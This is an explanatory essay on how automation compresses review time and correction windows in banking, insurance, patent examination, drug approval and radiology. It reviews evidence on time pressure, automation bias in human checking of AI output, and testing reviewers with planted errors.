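# How automation changes the time for human review and correction in regulated decisions

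## Why regulated decisions were split into stages

Banks, securities firms, insurers, benefit agencies and courts make many decisions under rules set by public authorities. Each decision settles what should happen in one case, such as whether to place an order, refuse a claim or raise a debt. For most of these institutions' history, decisions took effect in stages. One person decided, another approved, someone else moved the money or changed the record, and later somebody compared the books. People could find an error between stages and reverse it before it did much damage. Automation has shortened some stages, merged others and removed others. The effect on errors varies considerably by field, because some of the old checks caught a large share of mistakes and others were close to a formality even before computers.

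### The stages in a payment and in a claim

Most of these institutions have the same four stages: decision, authorisation, settlement and reconciliation. In authorisation, a second person or system approves the decision before anyone carries it out. In settlement, money, securities or a legal status changes hands. In reconciliation, the institution compares two independent records of the same events to find differences. Some organisations reconcile before they settle, some afterwards, and many do both.

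For example, a manufacturer might instruct its bank to pay a supplier £4,800. A clerk in the payments department reads the instruction, checks that the account holds enough money, and enters the amount, the date and the supplier's account number. The clerk might type £48,000 instead of £4,800, or swap two digits. A second employee then compares the entry with the original instruction. She can spot the extra zero if she looks at the original and not only at the clerk's screen. She can also check whether the person who signed for the manufacturer had authority to do so. The clerk cannot release a payment alone, so a clerk who invents a supplier needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to get the payment through.

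At settlement, the paying bank's balance falls by £4,800 and the balance of the supplier's bank rises by the same amount. A payment system will normally reject a payment with a nonexistent account number or no funds behind it, but a well-formed payment to the wrong account goes through. Later, the bank compares its own ledger with the payment system's statement, and the manufacturer compares its bank statement with its purchase records. These comparisons reveal duplicates and mismatched amounts. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from CPMI, a committee of central banks, defines reconciliation as verifying that two sets of records from two different entities match. The records must be independent because comparing a ledger with a copy of itself would not reveal errors. Reconciliation will also miss a forged invoice that a fraudster has added to the manufacturer's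 purchase records, because those records will match the bank statement.

An insurance claim follows much the same path. A householder reports a burst pipe and claims £3,000. The claims handler checks that the policy was in force on the day and covers water damage, then decides how much to pay. A senior colleague has to approve any amount above a certain sum, and may notice an exclusion that the handler overlooked or a repair estimate that looks too high. The insurer then pays. At the end of the month, its accounts department compares the payments made from its bank account with the approved claims, and finds any payment that was made twice or has no claim file.

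If the insurer instead wrongly refuses the householder's claim, no money leaves the bank, so the accounts department has no payment to check. A senior colleague may still catch the error at the authorisation stage if they review refusals as well as payments. After that, its discovery depends mostly on the householder, who has to know that the refusal was wrong and take the trouble to complain.

Benefit agencies use similar checks. *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's handbook for federal agencies, lists data matching, supervisory approval and supporting documents as controls to apply before a payment. Afterwards, agencies use reviews and recovery audits to find improper payments and get the money back.

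| Stage | Errors it can catch | Errors that tend to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Missing documents, a lapsed policy, an empty account | The decider's own slips |
| Authorisation | Typing errors, missing authority, fraud by one employee | Good forgeries, fraud by two employees together |
| Settlement | Account numbers that do not exist, lack of funds | Almost any well-formed wrong payment |
| Reconciliation | Duplicates, mismatched amounts, payments with no file | Errors that stand in both records, wrongful refusals |

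### Keeping duties apart

Authorisation adds little if the person who entered a transaction can also approve it under another login. The maker-checker rule, which bankers also call the four-eyes principle, therefore forbids the same person from doing both.

The Bank for International Settlements publishes the Core Principles that bank supervisors around the world work from. Under Principle 26, supervisors determine that a bank separates the functions of committing the bank, paying away its funds, and accounting for its assets and liabilities. The bank must also reconcile these processes. The detailed criteria include the four-eyes principle, which a bank can apply through cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. They also cover whether the back office, the staff who process and record what the dealers and lenders have agreed, has enough expertise and authority to challenge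 them.

GAO divides the work of public agencies along nearly the same lines, into authority, custody and accounting. The official who awards a grant should not also hold the funds or keep the books. GAO acknowledges that separation makes it harder for a manager to override the controls but cannot rule it out, because two or more employees may collude. If an office has too few people to separate the duties, managers have to design another control instead.

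Barings, the London merchant bank that collapsed in 1995, is the standard example of what happens without separation. Its losses arose in a Singapore subsidiary where the trader Nick Leeson was also general manager. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the official inquiry found that the subsidiary had not separated its front office, which traded, from its back office, which settled and recorded the trades. Leeson in effect controlled both. The external auditors and several supervisors also missed the bank's true position. Barings had both the stages and outside review, but the records available for comparison came from the back office Leeson controlled.

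Three years later the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) gave supervisors a general basis for judging a bank's controls. It covered all of a bank's business, whereas the committee's earlier guidance had dealt with particular activities, such as trading and derivatives.

### Bookkeeping and the clearing house

Comparing records is much older than any of these standards. Italian merchants developed double-entry bookkeeping in the late Middle Ages, and Luca Pacioli described it in a printed book in 1494. Merchants recorded each transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and total debits had to equal total credits. A clerk who copied a figure wrongly therefore found out when he totaled the books, unless he had entered the same wrong figure on both sides.

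Clearing houses extended the comparison from one firm's books to those of many banks. In eighteenth-century London, according to *Victorian Data Processing* in Communications of the ACM, each bank employed a "walk clerk" who carried cheques to the banks that had to pay them and returned with a bag of cash. Around 1770 the clerks began to meet in a public house in Lombard Street instead. *The history of interbank settlement arrangements* (Norman, Shaw and Speight, 2011) dates the daily settlement of the Bankers' Clearing House from 1775.

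Charles Babbage described the clearing house in 1832. Clerks dropped cheques into one another's boxes through the day, and at 5 p.m. an inspector collected what the debtor banks owed and paid it to the creditor banks. His final balance would be exactly zero if everyone's arithmetic was right. If the balance was not zero, the clerks could trace the mistake through the preprinted forms each bank had completed. This check could reveal errors in addition but not forgery, because a forged cheque that was added up correctly would also leave the balance at zero.

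New York's bankers opened their own clearing house in 1853 and fined clerks for errors that were not found quickly. A clerk paid nothing if an error was found soon, but he owed two or three dollars if it went undiscovered for an hour, and the fine then doubled and quadrupled as more time passed. The fines reputedly reduced the number of errors, according to Communications of the ACM. In London, banks switched in the 1850s from settling in banknotes to settling through accounts at the Bank of England. By about 1875 they were clearing nearly £20 million on an average day without coins or notes, according to Econlib's *The Clearing-House System*.

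### Finality and the correction window

An error is easy to undo only up to a certain point. For payments and securities, that point is usually finality, after which reversing a transaction requires the recipient's consent or a court order. CPMI describes final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, and as "a legally defined moment". Before that moment, a transfer may be provisional, meaning one of the parties still has a right to revoke it.

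A payment order can become irrevocable before the money moves. Switzerland's *Financial Market Infrastructure Ordinance* (2015) requires a payment system to specify the time after which nobody may change a payment order and the time at which the payment settles. A customer who discovers a mistake between those two times is too late to change the order.

The correction window is the time between a decision and the moment it can no longer be cheaply undone. After a payment becomes final, for example, a bank can still ask the recipient for its money back, or sue, but it bears the cost of trying and may recover nothing.

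GAO classifies controls by whether they act before or after this kind of event. A preventive control works before an unintended result occurs, and a detective control discovers the result afterwards so that someone can correct it. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the most cost-efficient use of resources. The effectiveness of a detective control, according to GAO, depends on how promptly someone takes corrective action. Reconciliation can be either kind. If it comes before settlement, it stops wrong payments from going out. If it comes after, clerks can do the same comparison just as carefully, but they will find the errors after the bank has paid.

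Review time, the time a reviewer spends on one case, is separate from the correction window, and either can be short when the other is long. A payment that waits overnight for the next day's settlement may get a five-second glance from the person who approves it. A large transfer can become final the instant an officer releases it, even if she studied it for twenty minutes.

Automation can shorten review time or the window for correction without shortening the other. Software that sends cases to reviewers faster cuts review time, even if settlement still happens at the end of the day. A bank that moves from a daily batch to CPMI's "real-time gross settlement", in which each payment settles individually as it arrives, closes the window, though its reviewers may have as much review time as before. Straight-through processing, which handles a transaction from start to finish with no manual step,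 cuts review time to zero for every case that passes the automatic tests, but it does not by itself close the window. A computer can match and confirm a share trade without human help, and the trade may still not settle until the following day.

### Delay by design and delay by accident

Some delays are deliberate. People who require a second signature accept the extra time in exchange for a second look. A cooling-off period gives a customer some days after signing a contract to withdraw without giving a reason. A limit on the size of loan that one officer may approve slows only the loans above it.

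Much of the old delay had no such purpose. Paper had to travel and offices closed at night. Operators of payment systems set cut-off times, after which an instruction waited for the next cycle. The London banks settled at 5 p.m., when the day's cheques had come in, and nobody seems to have chosen the hour to give them time to reconsider. Norman and colleagues explain the design of clearing arrangements almost wholly by cost and credit risk. Banks that offset what they owed one another and settled only the difference could hold less gold or fewer notes in reserve. In Canada, before the first clearing houses opened in 1887, the creditor bank decided how often to settle, presumably based on how much it trusted the debtor. Time to find mistakes was a by-product of these arrangements, and a bank that noticed a wrong entry at noon could correct it before any money moved at five.

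The difference matters when someone redesigns the process. A second signature is written into the manual and usually has a department that will defend it, but an overnight wait has neither protection. The team speeding up the system sees the wait as pure waste, and since nobody recorded the errors found during it, nobody can say how many will now get through. Still, not every wait is valuable, because leaving a claim in a tray over the weekend makes it no safer unless someone rereads it.

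### What delay costs

Waiting also does harm, often to people who did not make the error. The householder with the burst pipe needs a plumber this week. If the insurer takes two months over a sound claim, she has to borrow to pay for repairs or live with the damage. For someone who depends on a benefit payment, a careful procedure that takes six weeks may be worse than a hasty one that is occasionally wrong.

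The main risk of delayed settlement between financial firms is default. As long as one bank holds an unsettled claim on another, Norman and colleagues point out, it stands to lose the money if the other fails. London's goldsmith bankers understood this in the 1660s. They redeemed one another's notes every few days, and were willing to hold a reputable banker's notes for longer than a doubtful one's. In securities trading, a seller who has irrevocably delivered an asset can lose the full value of the deal if the buyer does not pay. A central counterparty is exposed to default because it stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) treats final settlement by the end of the agreed day as important, because putting it off until the next business day creates additional risk.

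Finality therefore protects the payee. A supplier who receives a final payment can ship the goods without fear that the payment will be reversed. If the payer has longer to correct mistakes, the payee must wait longer to be sure of the money.

Manual stages introduce errors as well as catch them. A clerk may miscopy a figure when transferring it from one form to another. Straight-through processing removes this kind of mistake because nobody re-enters the data. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less susceptible to human error. A paper system can also fail outright when volume rises, as happened to American brokers in the paperwork crisis of the late 1960s.

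### A worked example

A few numbers determine whether a faster process does more harm than a slow one. All the figures in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

An office makes 1,000 decisions a day and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. Authorisation catches 60% of these, so it stops 12 and lets 8 through. Reconciliation, which takes place before settlement, catches 75% of those 8, so 2 wrong decisions a day take effect.

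Now settlement becomes immediate. The deciders and reviewers are as accurate as before, but reconciliation comes after the money has moved, so all 8 errors that pass authorisation take effect. The accounts department will still find 6 of them, and the office can try to recover the money.

Next, volume rises fivefold, to 5,000 decisions a day, and the office keeps the same five reviewers. Each works six hours a day, for a total of 30 hours, so the average time per case falls from 108 seconds to 21.6. Suppose the detection rate at authorisation then falls from 60% to 30%. The number of wrong decisions that take effect rises from 2 to 14 per 1,000.

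| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Left after authorisation | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 seconds per case, reconciliation before settlement | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 108 seconds per case, immediate settlement | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 22 seconds per case, reconciliation before settlement | 20 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 22 seconds per case, immediate settlement | 20 | 14 | 14 |

Better decisions could make up for this. With a detection rate of 30%, 70% of errors get through, so to hold the harm at 2 per 1,000, the office can make no more than 2 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.9, wrong decisions per 1,000. It started with 20, so the person or system making the decisions must make about one-seventh as many errors as before.

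The factor of seven is the product of two losses. Immediate settlement accounts for a factor of 4, because reconciliation used to remove three-quarters of the errors that reached it. The shorter review accounts for a factor of 1.75, because the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 70%. In this invented office, closing the correction window does more harm than shortening the review. Even if the office hired 20 more people and restored the 108 seconds, it would still need decisions four times as accurate as the old ones.

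A rate per 1,000 also does not show the growth in volume. At 5,000 decisions a day and an unchanged error rate, 70 wrong decisions take effect daily, compared with 2 before. To keep the daily number at 2, the error rate would have to fall to 1/35 of its current level. The rate per 1,000 is the better measure if the extra 4,000 cases come from people who would otherwise have waited months for an answer, but the daily total is better if nobody would have opened those cases without the software, as with debts too small to justify a clerk's time.

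The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, so that reconciliation finds an error that authorisation missed as easily as any other. This is seldom true in real offices. Suppose reconciliation can catch 15 of the original 20 errors. If its 5 misses fall at random, about 2 of them will be among the 8 errors that authorisation also missed, as in the table. But if some errors are harder for both checks to detect, all 5 may be among those 8. Then 5 wrong decisions take effect under the old arrangement, and the move to immediate settlement adds 3 more, rather than the 6 in the table. Conversely, two checks that look for quite different things may together catch every error.

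Checks can fail together for ordinary reasons. A forged invoice can deceive both the clerk who enters it and the colleague who approves it, and its entry in the purchase ledger will then match the bank statement. The approver may trust a careful clerk and sign without reading, while the clerk takes less care because he knows that somebody will check. Employees can collude, or one person can control both stages, as Leeson did. Automation may add a common source of failure when the program that decides and the program that checks use the same faulty data. A human reviewer is then the only separate check left, and she may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

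## What less time does to the finding of errors

In the invented office of the worked example, reviewers who lost four-fifths of their time per case caught half as many errors. In a real office the drop might be larger, or there might be almost none. People who decide faster tend to make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off, and experiments have found the same in other animals, including insects. But a reviewer who has an hour for a ten-minute job can lose half an hour without harm. The trade-off matters only when time is scarce, and that has to be established for each kind of work.

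### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office is an unusually good place to study how having less time affects the finding of errors, because it cuts examiners' time per application on a fixed schedule as they are promoted. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to someone skilled in the field. She reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writes to the applicant with any grounds for rejection, and considers the reply. She spends 19 hours on an application on average. The office allows more time in complicated fields, and each promotion reduces the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%, so an examiner at pay grade GS-14 has about half as long for an application as a colleague at GS-7.

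Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, collected the records of 1.4 million applications that the patent office received from March 2001 and settled by July 2012. They used staff rosters to find the grade that each of some 9,000 examiners held at the time. They compared each examiner with herself rather than senior examiners with junior ones, because the people who stay and win promotion may have been more willing to grant patents from the start. To do this, they gave each examiner a separate baseline in the statistics (a "fixed effect") and estimated how her decisions changed after her own promotions.

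Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so a promoted examiner should not receive better inventions than before. To check this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at the share of applications from large organisations, which an examiner cannot influence. That share rose a little in the lower grades and hardly changed from GS-11 upwards.

The hours in the table apply to artificial-intelligence applications, while the grant rates cover all fields.

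| Grade | Hours per application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in points | Same, with years of experience separated out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

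Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the full series of promotions raises an examiner's grant rate by 9 to 19 points, depending on which examiners and controls they include. The patent office granted 68% of applications overall, so a rise of 19 points is large. They calculate that the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 points if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner.

Promoted examiners also searched less. Among the earlier documents listed on a granted patent, the share that the examiner, rather than the applicant, had found fell by 4 points from an average of 54.5%. Examiners also rejected fewer claims as obvious, which is the most laborious kind of rejection because they have to combine several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have done the same. Obviousness made up 45% of rejections on average, and its share fell by 4.4 points between GS-7 and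 GS-14. Rejections because an invention was useless or of a kind that nobody may patent, which require no search, did not fall.

Examiners seem to adjust eventually to having less time per application. The grant rate jumps on promotion and then drifts down within the grade. Examiners with nine or more years at GS-14 had a grant rate about 7 percentage points lower than in their first years at that grade.

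Some promotions also loosen supervision, which could produce the same results. Up to the first stage of GS-13, a colleague with signing authority must review an examiner's decisions. After that, the examiner may sign her first letters to applicants alone, and at GS-14 she may sign everything. Frakes and Wasserman point out that the grant rate also rose at the earlier promotions, which leave the formal review in place. They concede that supervisors may informally relax as an examiner gains seniority. But an examiner who was slacking would have no obvious reason to cut back on the slowest kind of rejection in particular. To produce these results, supervisors would also have to relax at each promotion and then become stricter again over the following years, which seems unlikely.

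The paper's table suggests that supervision matters too. After controlling for experience, the last two promotions raise the grant rate by 2.7 and 3.1 points, more than any earlier promotion, although they cut hours by the smallest share (about 8% each in artificial intelligence, compared with 10% to 13% for earlier promotions). More than half of the 10.8-point increase therefore coincides with gaining the right to sign alone. Without the control for experience, the increases are nearly even across promotions, so the table cannot show how much of the effect is due to reduced time.

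A higher grant rate is also only indirect evidence of error, because nobody checked the decisions against a correct answer. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner who cannot state a ground for rejection must grant the patent. Examiners who run out of time will therefore tend to err by granting. But a rise in grants could also mean that examiners had stopped rejecting applications that met the requirements. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average, and look for signs that the extra patents were poor.

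The study's best evidence comes from renewals. Owners renewed 89% of patents at four years. The estimated rate was 22 percentage points lower for patents an examiner issued at GS-14 than for those the same examiner issued at GS-7. But an owner may abandon a valid patent that earns nothing, so renewal measures value better than validity. Citations by later patents give weaker support, since they were slightly more frequent for patents issued in the middle grades than at GS-7, and about as frequent at GS-14 as at GS-7.

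The range of 9 to 19 points comes from the working paper, which had not gone through peer review. The abstract of the published version, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) in the Review of Economics and Statistics, repeats the findings on scrutiny, grants and quality but does not give the sizes of the effects.

### Patents on medicines

Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, came closer to counting errors. They studied patents on medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using two markers of legal validity. They focused on "secondary" patents, which cover features such as a drug's dose or whether it comes as a capsule or a gel. These patents can keep cheaper copies off the market after the patent on the active ingredient expires, so granting one wrongly costs patients and insurers money.

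This time, Frakes and Wasserman knew the exact day of each promotion. When an examiner was promoted, their secondary patents became 10 percentage points less likely to be valid, but the likelihood returned to its old level within a year. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners improve with experience but are set back by the shorter time allowance that comes with each promotion, so they would have done even better with their old hours. The recovery could also mean that examiners learn to work in less time and the lasting damage is small. But a separate estimate across the grades implies that 50% more time would make an invalid secondary patent 10 percentage points less likely.

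Two other results make time a more convincing explanation than supervision. In February 2010 the office gave examiners of every grade two more hours per application, and the validity marker rose. The shorter hours that came with promotion had no effect on patents for active ingredients, although they harmed another kind of decision under the same schedule. Frakes and Wasserman had predicted this, because a chemical structure defines the invention clearly and the office has good tools for searching structures. An examiner with 18 hours for such an application may already have all the time she can use.

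### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Unlike an hourly allowance, a deadline leaves most of a review unaffected but forces reviewers to decide at the end, even if they still have doubts.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced such deadlines for the FDA and charged drug manufacturers fees to pay for more reviewers. By 2008 the agency was promising decisions on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Although no law compelled the agency to meet these targets, the average review shortened from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, which gave patients earlier access to useful medicines.

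Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Jerry Avorn and Evan James Zucker, examined the effect on safety in a March 2008 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. Their data covered new drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, according to Harvard Magazine. After the Act, approvals bunched in the two months before a deadline, and Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that many drugs won approval "right up against the deadline".

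According to the trade magazine MM+M, the FDA had approved 97 drugs in the two-month window since 1993, and 14% of them later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 other drugs. HealthDay's *Drugs Approved Under Deadline More Likely to Run Into Trouble Later* puts the likelihood of a safety withdrawal at more than five times as high, while Carpenter told the Harvard News Office it was two to three times as high. These estimates may use different comparison groups, since the researchers compared deadline approvals with several sets of drugs from other points in the review cycle.

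The drugs approved at the deadline could have been riskier to begin with, and so would have caused more trouble under any timetable. The FDA can approve a drug with clean trial results early, while a drug with a worrying side effect may keep reviewers busy until the last week. Comparing them with drugs approved shortly after a deadline helps separate the effect of the deadline from the risk of the drug, since those drugs also took a long time to review. Carpenter argues that an agency learns about a drug for as long as it reviews it, and that a deadline makes it stop too soon. He recommended more staff and a more flexible timetable.

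*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a larger data set on the timing and quality of decisions. It again found that decisions piled up before deadlines, and it linked the deadlines to safety problems after approval. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) disputed this analysis.

Errors in the data could greatly affect the drug results because serious safety problems are rare. The 2008 percentages amount to about 14 drugs in the two-month window and six or seven outside it. If a researcher had wrongly placed just four of the 14 in the window, the ratio between the two groups would fall from about five to less than two and a half. The drug results are still a good reason to watch the last weeks before a deadline. But they are much less secure than the patent results, which come from more than a million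 decisions.

### Radiologists at double speed

In an experiment published in 2015, researchers measured how long each of five hospital radiologists normally took to report on scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at normal speed and 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. If speed had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about three times in a hundred.

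The percentages are misses per scan. Many scans contain no abnormalities, so the radiologists presumably missed a higher share of the abnormalities that were there. The sample is also tiny. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin criticised research in this area for drawing general conclusions from a few readers and a limited number of images. A radiologist who has to double her speed for an afternoon may also do worse than one who has always read quickly.

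Another experiment shows why it is not enough to measure misses alone. Fourteen radiologists read 90 images in three batches at different speeds, and they raised fewer false alarms under time pressure. A radiologist who reports only the most obvious findings will raise fewer false alarms but may also overlook more disease. Similarly, a loan officer who approves every application raises no false alarms because she flags nothing, including the bad applications. Researchers have long treated a person monitoring a machine as a signal detector, with both an ability to tell good cases from bad and a threshold for reporting a problem. Time pressure can affect either.

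Records of routine work give weaker and more confusing evidence. Among radiologists who read brain and spine scans, shifts with a diagnostic error averaged 46.6 examinations and shifts without one averaged 34.1, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*. Some of this difference would be expected even if nobody became less careful, because a shift with 37% more examinations offers 37% more opportunities for a mistake. The errors on busy shifts were more often failures to see something than failures to interpret it, which is consistent with hurried looking but does not prove it.

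AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison that found no link between reporting speed and errors. CT reports with an error had taken 25.8 minutes on average, compared with 25.0 for similar reports without one. For X-rays, the averages were 1.2 and 1.0 minutes. Only 27 CT reports and 30 X-ray reports had errors, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. Difficult images also take longer and cause more mistakes, which could hide a benefit from slower reading.

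A much larger set of routine examinations suggests that extra time can do very little to improve detection. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed 4,862 bowel scans. Radiologists spent an average of 30.5 minutes on scans in which they found nothing wrong, and those who took 16% longer over such scans had a polyp detection rate only 1% higher.

These results are compatible if reviewers find most errors in the first minutes of a check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a theoretical paper on the time that AI saves, discusses detection curves such as 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the time spent checking and α describes how quickly the reviewer finds errors. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in 60 seconds. On this curve she would catch 68% in 30 seconds and 99% in 120. Halving her time lowers her detection rate by 22 percentage points, while doubling it raises the rate by only 9. A hospital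 that already allows half an hour for a scan may be far along the flat part of the curve, but an office that allows 20 seconds for a file probably is not.

The curve also suggests that the worked example is too optimistic about its invented office. If reviewers there catch 60% of errors in 108 seconds, the formula predicts that they will catch 17% in 21.6 seconds, not the assumed 30%. Real checking may not follow this formula. Some tasks have a minimum time below which a reviewer learns nothing, such as the time it takes to open an attachment.

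### Checking a machine's advice against the clock

A reviewer who checks software's output starts with a proposed answer. She may overlook a problem that the software failed to flag (an omission error) or accept something it got wrong (a commission error). Automation bias can cause both kinds of error. The proposed answer may also act as an anchor, pulling her own estimate towards it even if she doesn't adopt it.

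Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested how a time limit affected 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff as they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The estimate matters because a genetic test may give a false result if the sample contains too few tumour cells; for one common method, the minimum is 25%.

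Each participant first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an estimate from a working AI program. The program was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on many others. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the program by dividing the distance a participant moved towards its estimate by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining. For example, someone who said 20% alone, saw the program's estimate of 40% and then said 30% would score 0.5. Scores range from 0, for ignoring the advice, to 1, for adopting it completely.

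| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI estimate | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Correct judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases, in points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Participants followed wrong advice across the 25% threshold in about 7% of cases, both with and without the countdown, but their answers were further from the truth when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent.

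The evidence on severity is thin because it comes from 19 cases on each side, and individual errors varied so widely that chance could easily explain the gap between 19.4 and 27.8. The finding on reliance is firmer because it draws on all the images, and the difference between 0.49 and 0.55 was statistically significant. Rosbach and colleagues calculated the 7% from all 560 estimates, including those for which the program was right, so it does not measure how often people accept wrong advice. Some participants might also have changed their minds in the second round without any advice.

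The program reduced the average error but did less well at judging which side of the 25% threshold a case fell on, which determines whether a genetic test is reliable. In 67 cases, participants switched from their own side of the threshold to the program's. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38. An institution that looked only at average accuracy would have missed that these switches did more harm than good.

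Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The program's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the participant's own first estimate did, and the program's influence grew under the countdown. Participants relied on it less if they were experienced or had felt confident working alone, and more if they felt confident working with the program. Among the earlier studies they review, Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended more on automation when short of time, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended on it less. How long the advice takes to use may matter. A single number saves time, but a hurried person might skip a long explanation.

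People also accept wrong answers when nobody hurries them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where human help should have been most valuable. When the model was right, seeing its answers made people considerably more accurate. On the 76 questions the model got wrong, participants adopted an incorrect answer more than half the time. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

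The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to stay alert to automation bias and override the output. Bauer points out that an outsider can see whether a company has appointed and trained such people, but not whether they would catch a mistake.

Interviews help explain why reviewers may not use extra time when they are given it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI systems said they decided how closely to check based on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the system had reached its output. Some deliberately checked less, while others noticed only afterwards that they had been clicking and prompting without thinking about the content.

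*Counting the Bandages* treats checking as an economic choice, and a short calculation shows what happens when the reviewer trusts the machine too much. Suppose a share q of outputs is wrong, and an error survives s seconds of checking with probability e^(−αs). Each second costs c and each undetected error costs H. The total cost per case is cs + Hqe^(−αs), and it is lowest when

qe^(−αs) = c/(αH).

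The left side is the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through. The right side does not contain q. A reviewer who knows the true error rate therefore checks bad software for longer than good software, and lets through the same number of errors per output in both cases.

Now suppose she believes the error rate is 2% when it is actually 10%. If she wants undetected errors in only 0.85% of outputs, she stops after about a third of the necessary time and leaves them in 4.25%, five times as many as she intended. She needs to know the real error rate; more time would not help, because she already stops before her time runs out. More time would help a reviewer who knows the rate but faces a ten-second countdown.

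A short check therefore does not prove automation bias. As *Counting the Bandages* points out, a well-informed worker would also check little if mistakes had minor consequences, as they usually do in an experiment. Whether the escape rate stays constant also depends on the shape of the detection curve, and the rate changes if errors become harder or easier to find as checking continues.

Even a conscientious reviewer may have too many cases to check each one properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI model's grades for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the model was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline grades. This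 could use the time better if they were right about where the errors were.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by mixing cases it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. The reviewers may know that test cases exist but must not be able to recognise them. Someone outside the team keeps a list of the test cases and, if a reviewer approves one, removes it before it takes effect. The 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems the same way. It planted 63 flaws in software, and the finalists' systems found 54 of them (86%), according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026).

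Suppose an insurer plants 200 wrong decisions among a month's files, and its reviewers catch 130. The measured detection rate is 65%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 58% and 72%. If the insurer had planted only 20 and the reviewers had caught 13, the measured rate would still be 65%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 86%.

In the same month the reviewers also find 390 genuine errors. If they catch genuine errors as often as planted ones, there were 600 in total (390 ÷ 0.65), and the reviewers missed 210. Without the test, the insurer would have known only about the 390, and a manager might have assumed that a drop in that number meant fewer mistakes.

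The estimate depends on whether the planted errors resemble real ones. A clerk who invents test cases will probably think of missing signatures and misplaced decimal points, which reviewers find easily. The insurer can do better by copying mistakes that complaints and appeals have revealed. It should include wrongful refusals, since these rarely show up in the accounts. It also needs to record how often reviewers object to files that contain no errors, because a reviewer could otherwise score 100% by objecting to every file.

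A reviewer who is good at finding errors in general may be bad at finding the ones the software makes, especially if she reads its answer before forming her own view. To measure this, Ghanem proposes dividing her miss rate on the software's errors by her miss rate on errors planted independently of it. A ratio of 1 means that the software and the reviewer fail independently, while a higher ratio means that they tend to fail on the same cases.

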